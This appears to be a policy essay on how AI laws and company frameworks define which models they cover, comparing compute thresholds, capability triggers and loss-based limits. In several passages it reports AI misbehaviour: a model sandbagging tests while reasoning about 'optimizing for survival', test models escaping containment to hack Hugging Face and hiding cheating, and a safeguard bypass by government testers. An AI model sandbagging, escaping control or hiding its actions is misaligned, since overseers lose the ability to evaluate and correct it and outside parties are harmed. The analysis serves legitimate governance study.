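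Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting less fine-tuning than these laws do, including it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. By a standard formula relating compute to prediction error, 14.4% more compute reduces a model's error by 2%, which is about the smallest improvement researchers can reliably detect. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 14% in fine-tuning. The total, about 1.03 × 10^26, exceeds the state threshold, but under the 15% rule the fine-tuning wouldn't count and the model would stay out of scope.

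Their rule would spare regulators from tracking trivial changes. At the end of 2024, one popular model-sharing website hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But a small amount of additional training sometimes matters a great deal. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. No rule for adding up operations can fully account for these gains.

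Developers can also use model expansion, in which they copy a small model's trained parameters into a larger model, add new parameters and continue training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. If training a model from scratch would take 1.6 × 10^26 operations and expansion halves that, the developer uses 8 × 10^25 and stays below the state threshold even if every operation counts toward it.

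Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for developers that use expansion, from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^25. This would treat equally capable models more equally. However, compute thresholds are attractive mainly because they leave little to argue about, and under this change the developer and the regulator could disagree about whether a technique counts as expansion and how much compute it saved.

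### Distillation

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher," can save more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can cut compute by a factor of up to about ten. In one set of experiments they cite, however, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

The EU counts the computing used to generate a model's training data, but this may add little to the total for a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's output. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a teacher with 400 billion parameters would use about 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens. If training the student takes another 8 × 10^24, the total is 8.8 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training the teacher might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, but the EU's rules apparently don't add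 those to the student's total.

*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, points out that a developer might not escape the AI Act this way, because regulators can also use benchmarks and other evidence to find that a model has high-impact capabilities. California and New York define a frontier model by compute alone, so such evidence can't bring a model under their definitions.

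A developer could also keep the teacher secret and sell only the student. This would help the developer less under the state laws than Pistillo and Villalobos feared, because training the teacher would make the company a frontier developer even if it used the teacher only internally. But if it never released the teacher, it could apparently sell the student without publishing a report on either model.

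Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first rule would cover small models that do little more than correct spelling on a phone. The second would often overcorrect, since distillation reduced compute by a factor of only two and a half in the experiments above.

### Extra computation at the time of use

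A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute to run it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential methods, in which the model writes a longer chain of reasoning, from parallel ones, in which it produces many answers and a program picks the best or most common. Both use compute after training, so thresholds based on training compute don't count it.

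Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing per request can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26. The gains usually level off after that, but they continue in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more computing per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. One likely reason is that a program can often check a proof or run code, which makes it easier to find a good answer among thousands.

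Cost limits how widely anyone can do this. Suppose an ordinary request costs one cent. With 1,000 times the computing, it would cost $10, and a service that answers a million requests a day would pay $10 million a day instead of $10,000. A company probably wouldn't spend that much just to avoid publishing a safety framework. But someone who wants help with a single cyberattack may be willing to pay $10, and frontier laws are partly about such cases.

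*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a threshold that counts computation during use would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The developer couldn't calculate the total before training, since customers might later run the model for a second or a week. That would remove one of the main advantages of compute thresholds and recreate New York City's problem with hiring software, where coverage depended on how each customer used it. The paper also argues that an older model is unlikely to make good use of 100,000 times more computing without substantial further research.

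| What the developer does | Do the EU's rules count it? | Do California's and New York's? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes its own model | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tunes another company's model | If it adds a large enough share of the original compute | If its own training exceeds the threshold |
| Expands its own smaller model | Probably, with no adjustment for savings | Probably, with no adjustment for savings |
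| Distills a larger model | The student's training and the data generation | The student's training |
| Uses more computing per request | No | No |

### Who checks the number?

Regulators have little means of checking the compute totals that developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU's rules and the revoked American order both relied on self-reported figures. Neither government had set up an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. A developer that understated its total to stay below a threshold would therefore be hard to catch.

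Honest developers can also get different totals for the same training run, because the usual estimate leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a formula that includes it. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 126 layers and an attention width of 16,384, attention adds about 2% with training sequences of 8,192 tokens and about a third with sequences of 131,072. Most training uses short sequences, so the difference is usually small, but it could still decide whether a model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations is covered. Heim and Koessler consider the exact method unimportant because training runs grow about fourfold a year. That is true of the general trend, but a developer near the threshold has a reason to prefer the method that gives the lower total.

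Cloud companies could check many of these figures, since they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use, but one company's records don't cover a developer's own data centers or the chips it rents elsewhere. Chips that securely count their own operations would give a more complete count, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

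### How quickly does a threshold age?

Suppose producing a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. The same ability would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and about 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below even the EU's threshold. The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement, and estimates of that rate vary widely.

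| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Small experiments covering 2019 to 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 2 times | Low end of published estimates | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | The example above | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | High end of published estimates | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
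| 10 times | Rumors about AI companies | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

The published range of two to six times comes from research that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite. The lowest rate is based on *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, in which Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods and public datasets from different years and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that over six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the state threshold, so progress at the frontier may well have been faster.

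*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains how companies might arrive at figures like ten times a year for efficiency gains. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of 3.3 times. But some new methods work better in larger runs. If the company had used its new methods with 10^25 operations, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated depends on how fast the computing needed for the same ability falls. Companies' figures probably overstate that rate if they come from ever larger runs.

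Progress may have sped up in 2026. OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models, before later training such as reinforcement learning, predict text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since February, at a rate of 0.156 a year.

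Models can improve through more compute as well as better methods, but a compute threshold ages only as methods become more efficient, so a sevenfold acceleration in this measure doesn't mean that thresholds now age seven times as fast. Suppose matching a new model with last year's methods would have taken 30 times last year's compute. The threshold aged by a factor of three if the developer used ten times the compute and became three times as efficient, but by a factor of ten if it used three times the compute and became ten times as efficient. OpenAI's chart plots prediction error against release date rather than compute, so readers can't tell from it which of these happened.

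gw's Shortform (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the jump was a delayed increase in scale. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training runs for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives more weight to efficiency, calling it a very large component of the acceleration in AI research. Both could be right, because accumulated research also makes training more efficient. The acceleration is a good reason to review thresholds more often, but it doesn't provide a new rate for the table.

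### More models above a fixed line

Thresholds also cover more models as computing grows. At the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, around 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and no known model exceeded 10^26. By April 2025, the counts were about 30 and two, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

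| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning assumed that the total computing used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They estimated how much of it would go to training models for release, then divided that amount among training runs of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their database includes only notable models, which biases the counts downward, especially for models far behind the frontier. The forecasts also aren't direct counts of regulated models, because some models may never be available in Europe and the AI Act may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose AI.

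If each model takes the same amount of work to oversee, an EU office with enough staff for 30 models would need more than five times as many people for 165. The rules would also start to burden smaller companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and they cite research finding that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $10 million after six years.

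California and New York are better protected than the EU against a threshold that catches too many models, because they also have a revenue test. A start-up that spends $10 million on a run just above 10^26 operations would owe only the basic duties. A developer with five frontier models can also write one safety framework for all of them. The basic duties are a modest burden, but they may be hard to justify if hundreds of harmless models meet the same definition.

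A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of covered models steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a law covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But such a threshold would make dangerous models easier to miss. Suppose that each year the largest run grows fourfold and training becomes three times as efficient. After two years, the threshold is 16 times higher, while producing a given ability takes a ninth of the compute. A model that was just above the old threshold could then have an equally capable successor trained with about 1/144 of the compute needed to reach the new threshold.

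### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a poor guide to risk. In Ansari's summary, the relationship between the two is unstable, and a larger training run doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also don't account for what people do with a model after training. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, which draws on Hooker's essay, suggests that policymakers consider dynamic thresholds, clearer rules for counting operations, and other ways to decide which models need scrutiny. Cohere builds models and might benefit from narrower rules, but clearer counting rules would also help regulators.

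Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean more risk, but each link is loose. In a simple statistical model where each link has a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.73. But they argue that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold, which should serve only as a first filter that triggers notification, testing and risk assessment. The results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. They compare such a threshold to environmental rules that require a fuller study when a contaminant reaches a certain concentration.

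Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had roughly the same prediction error after initial training as the older GPT-4o. Yet o3 scored 149 on capability and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. That fits Hooker's view that compute thresholds can overlook important gains. It also weakens Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the initial training run, which they based partly on later training usually using only around 1% of total compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* associates the recent acceleration with both heavier reinforcement learning and more computing when models are used.

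But a first filter only has to flag o3 for testing, not show that it is much better than GPT-4o. If the initial training run already exceeded the threshold, regulators would have had reason to test both models, and the tests could have revealed the difference.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is harder to reconcile with the reply that thresholds are a first filter. DeepSeek made R1 by adding reinforcement learning to its V3 model, whose training is usually estimated at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The later training would have had to use twice as much compute as the original run to reach that threshold. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well on mathematics and coding as OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading reasoning models. A filter meant to find models worth testing should probably have flagged R1, though these results don't prove that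 it was dangerous.

Treating a compute threshold as a first filter deals with over-inclusion much better than under-inclusion. Later tests can show that a harmless model needs no special safeguards, but nobody has to run those tests on a dangerous model that the threshold misses. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators should update thresholds and may need to add other measures, such as the number of users. They also expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. The rise of reasoning models and the faster progress of 2026 make gradual change less certain.

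Experts disagree on whether to raise or lower the EU's compute threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 operations, while Pistillo and Villalobos would lower it to 10^24 for distilled models. The higher threshold would cover fewer harmless models, and the lower one would catch more models that are capable despite being trained with less compute. Regulators could adopt both, but a company with a model trained using 5 × 10^24 operations would then have a strong reason to argue that its training method wasn't distillation.

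## Do capability triggers avoid these problems?

Capability triggers avoid the main problem with compute thresholds because they depend on what a model can do instead of how much computation was used to train it. They impose duties once a model can, or probably can, do a specified dangerous thing, such as break into well-defended computers. But someone has to judge whether a model has reached that point, and so far it has usually been the company that built it. AI developers are therefore in much the same position as the New York employers who decided for themselves whether the hiring law applied to them.

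### From a named danger to a safeguard

Most capability triggers today are in safety frameworks, documents in which developers publish their risk thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says developers name in advance the abilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards, then tie decisions about the model to test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability.

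The table follows the cybersecurity trigger as OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026.

| Step | What OpenAI did | What it had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Name a danger | Defined High capability as removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | Which harms are bad enough to track |
| Choose tests | Used hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications and simulated networks | How closely the tests resemble real attacks |
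| Set a pass mark | Chose scores that would suggest High capability | How often a model must succeed |
| Judge the result | Treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out | How much doubt to accept |
| Apply safeguards | Trained the model to refuse some requests, monitored users and restricted access | How much risk may remain |

OpenAI's framework tracks only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the definition quoted in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A cyberattack that killed 200 people could therefore be catastrophic under California's law but too small for OpenAI's triggers, although the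 company says it has other safety measures for smaller harms.

Tests can make a model look weaker than it is. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it judges capability thresholds, because a model that declines to answer a biology question may still know the answer. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is a harder problem, and one that thresholds based on training compute avoid. Apollo Research, which evaluated GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about biology or chemistry. In some cases, its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

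A model's result depends as much on the pass mark as on the test. In OpenAI's simulated networks, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 81% of the time under that rule, but 10% of the time with a single attempt. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

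OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below the High threshold because its performance wasn't consistent enough. But on the benchmark that OpenAI associates with consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The improvement in the simulated networks is better evidence of a real change.

A group of company leaders reviews the results and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's top management can reject the recommendation. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which also leaves a lot to judgment. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours devising a way around GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards. Their method worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests when they could try each one up to 200 times. OpenAI still considered the risk low enough, partly because it could detect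 and ban people who misused the model.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and conclude that the overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) compares what the framework permits with what it claims, and reaches the conclusion in its title. That conclusion seems reasonable given how much discretion the framework leaves OpenAI, but OpenAI has held models back under it.

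### What triggers catch that compute misses

A good capability trigger can catch a dangerous model regardless of how it was made. OpenAI's framework covers distilled models and small updates if their abilities jump unexpectedly. It also covers major new agents used only inside the company, and existing models when a change such as releasing the weights makes their earlier assessment outdated. OpenAI tests models at their highest settings with the best available supporting software, so the results should reflect gains from reinforcement learning and from extra computing per request. A capability test would have been more likely than the EU's compute threshold to flag DeepSeek's R1.

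Triggers also single out models that have become dangerous in a particular way. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical hacking ability, and slowed its development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the Critical threshold because it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A compute threshold would have treated Astra the same as a very large model that was bad at hacking.

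The drawback of capability triggers is timing, because a developer can't test for hacking until it has a working model. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. A trigger that applies only when a company is about to release a model would come too late for this kind of harm.

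Crossing a threshold also uses up compute and delays training, which gives a company a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. By then, OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

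Companies are also running out of ways to show that a model is safely below a threshold. A model that fails an easy hacking test probably can't carry out a serious attack, but passing the test doesn't show whether it can. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers justify releases partly by putting an upper limit on the risk. Once models pass nearly every available test, a company must either assume the danger is present, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability, or rely more heavily on its own judgment.

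### The safeguards that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't get

Days after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, which is mainly about two columns of a table.

One column lists the safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability, including protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment." The column gives no further condition. But the column describing the risks refers to a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

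OpenAI said in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so it concluded that the requirement didn't apply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

Calvin's side has the better reading, because a requirement listed without a condition normally has none. But the ambiguity predates the accusation. Ten months earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) summarized the same table as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

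Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption depended on long-range autonomy, which the company acknowledged it had no robust tests for. It relied instead on substitutes and expert judgment. In OpenAI's favor, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, a security firm, gave it. But US government testers saw it keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

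OpenAI assumed the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but it didn't make the same assumption about autonomy. It could also have met the requirement more easily than the dispute suggests. Its framework lists a lack of autonomous capability as one of the claims that can support a case for safety against misalignment. OpenAI could therefore have made that argument in a safeguards report, but instead used it to explain why it didn't need one. OpenAI concedes in the system card that its existing monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report.

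SB 53 made this a possible violation of law rather than just a dispute about a voluntary promise, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed.

If a court did hear such a case, it would have to interpret a scope clause written by the defendant. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires little more than that companies choose a plan, describe it honestly and follow it, changing it when necessary. Regulators can enforce these plans without writing technical standards themselves, but companies also have a reason to promise less or to use vaguer terms.

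OpenAI had also left a model out of its usual safety reporting in April 2025. It released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that none was needed because the model wasn't a frontier model. The next day, it issued the framework and promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release." The framework's list of what it covers gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term. OpenAI may have had a point, since GPT-4.1 wasn't its most capable model. But a promise that applies only to frontier models is weak if the company can decide after building a model whether it counts as one. SB 53's compute threshold at least takes that decision away from the company for duties under the law.

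### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Some triggers concern AI that speeds up AI research, because abilities might then improve faster than people can test them. Under one of OpenAI's measures, this capability is Critical when a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 and that pace lasts several months. If the pace had to last three months, the company would make 15 months of progress by 2024 standards before it met the measure. OpenAI itself calls this a lagging indicator, and it also has an earlier indicator, a research agent with superhuman ability.

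Anthropic deals with the delay by applying its own threshold to observed or expected acceleration. This lets it act before the evidence is complete, but outsiders will find an expectation harder to check than a measurement.

Anthropic's first case in 2026 for being below the threshold didn't convince the evaluator METR. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February risk report, points out that the company relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of its staff's use of AI. In METR's view, the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size and wording, and because people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

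In November, METR published an independent assessment of the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in its amended S-1 (a filing companies make before selling shares to the public) that it had met its threshold. But it said it had based the decision on expected progress and future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

If Anthropic had relied on observed acceleration, outsiders could have asked when it began and whether the company should have acted earlier. A company that relies on expectations can act sooner, but it also has more control over the date. Investors can hold Anthropic responsible for a misleading filing, which provides some protection against a careless statement.

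Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could catch a threshold decision that the internal evidence doesn't support. Whether the public could check their work would depend on how much they were allowed to publish.

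### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to define the danger itself. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced in September 2026, would make a capability trigger the basis for a prohibition. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, define superintelligence in two ways:

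1. AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so;
2. AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill also lists "precursor" traits that would put a system under the ban. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the bill would prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands.

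In November, the magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalize today's AI. The objection is serious because whether a model exceeds human performance depends largely on which humans and tasks are used for comparison. Even within laboratory biology, OpenAI's tests found that GPT-5.3-Codex beat the median expert on questions about problems in virology experiments but fell short of the median expert at finding errors in laboratory procedures. An ordinary person would presumably have scored worse than the experts on both tests.

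Whether a model can subvert a shutdown command also depends heavily on the test. A programming agent with full control of a computer could probably delete a script meant to stop it, but might have no way to interfere with a power switch in another building. A model that has the ability may not be inclined to use it. Congress could reasonably ban the ability anyway, since inclinations may be harder to test, but it would have to specify which controls the model must be unable to defeat.

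The sponsors can reply that if today's systems already have these traits, the law should reach them. The bill followed the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment in that attack and tried to hide their cheating. Sanders argues that companies shouldn't make systems more advanced when their own leaders admit they don't fully understand the technology and are losing control of it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

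If the sponsors want to stop machines far beyond human ability, the definition is much too broad, because current programming agents might meet it. It may be about right if the aim is to stop companies from building systems they can't reliably contain, but then "superintelligence" is a misleading name for what the law bans.

A prohibition also makes mistakes in either direction more serious. If OpenAI overestimates a model's hacking ability, it monitors some users unnecessarily, but a regulator making the same mistake under this bill would outlaw the model. If the regulator underestimated a model that could overthrow a government, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. No one can safely test that ability directly, so the regulator would have to infer it from lesser skills. This is the best reason to list precursors, provided each one is specific enough to test. Casar has since called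 a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's leaders have proposed something between a compute threshold and a capability trigger. In the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safeguards improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ."

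Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every next word fragment. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code. That is a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments each time. When the loss reached about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems.

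Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss doesn't become outdated when training gets more efficient. If a developer reaches a loss of 0.76 with a tenth of the computing, the model still reaches the limit. Developers can also measure loss before the later stages of training. Mowshowitz considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several, and thanks OpenAI for publishing its figures despite some disadvantage to itself.

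Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds three drawbacks in using it to set limits. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes them and reproduces some of his figures. The main drawback is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. The table adds an imaginary limit of 0.88, which a model crosses if its loss is lower:

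| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index | Past a limit of 0.88? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

This limit would stop GPT-4.5 but allow o1 and o3, which both score higher than it on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same problem on a smaller scale, because they had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

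Kaplan also warns that developers could change the measured loss through their choice of training data or the format of the test. For example, a company approaching a limit could make its model worse at predicting code by leaving some code out of the first stage of training, then teach it programming later. He adds that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. That would be the same kind of avoidance as designing a car to count as a truck, except that the redesigned product might be worse than the one the rule was meant to stop.

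OpenAI's proposal is more complex than a single cap on loss. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested combining loss with other measurements, and allowing labs past each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on their essay, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, but until someone sets a number and enforces it, nothing prevents a lab from going ahead.

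The companies' present loss figures can't be compared directly, either, because each company measures loss on its own private code, and the same model would get a lower loss on more repetitive code. Kaplan says outsiders can compare how fast the companies' losses are falling, but not the losses themselves. A shared test could fix this if an independent body kept it secret, since a developer that trained on the test would get an artificially low loss.

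Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, but applying them would again require much of the judgment that a single number avoids. Kaplan's post also proposes putting outside evaluators inside the labs, and The Rupture Brief found no such check in either of OpenAI's essays.

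## Which drafting choices make a scope clause harder to escape?

A scope clause is harder to escape when a company that considers itself exempt has to tell a regulator so, give reasons, and expect that someone may check them. New York City's hiring law requires none of this, so the public can learn little from a missing audit. The EU's AI Act requires it of some companies. Other remedies include putting filings in one place, covering whole companies instead of single models, and updating thresholds on a schedule. Most are too new to have produced much evidence.

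### Presuming that a model is covered

New York in effect treats a silent employer as exempt until someone shows otherwise. A developer whose model passes the EU's compute threshold is in the opposite position, because the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk and the developer has to argue its way out. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the relevant provision, gives the procedure:

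1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will meet it.
2. With the notification, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model counts as posing systemic risk.

The two-week deadline can pass before training begins. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112*, developers set aside computing power in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. Suppose a developer books 20,000 chips that will each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The run will pass 10^25 operations after about 14 and a half days, but the developer could work that out on the day it books the chips. If it books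 them a month ahead, the deadline passes about two weeks before training starts.

According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines say that a developer can rebut the presumption only with arguments about the model's capabilities. That seems to rule out pleading that the company is small or well-intentioned. Most of the evidence will come from the developer's own tests, so the Commission will face the same difficult judgments that capability triggers involve, but doubt will count against the developer. OpenAI excused GPT-5.3-Codex from a safeguard without robust tests of the model's autonomy. Under the EU's procedure, evidence that weak should leave a model covered.

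The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption misses. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria in an annex that it can update. This power could reach a model like DeepSeek's R1, which apparently fell below the threshold. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons, and if it loses it has to wait another six months. These limits prevent endless appeals, but a small developer designated by mistake would carry the heavier duties for at least six months unless a court intervened.

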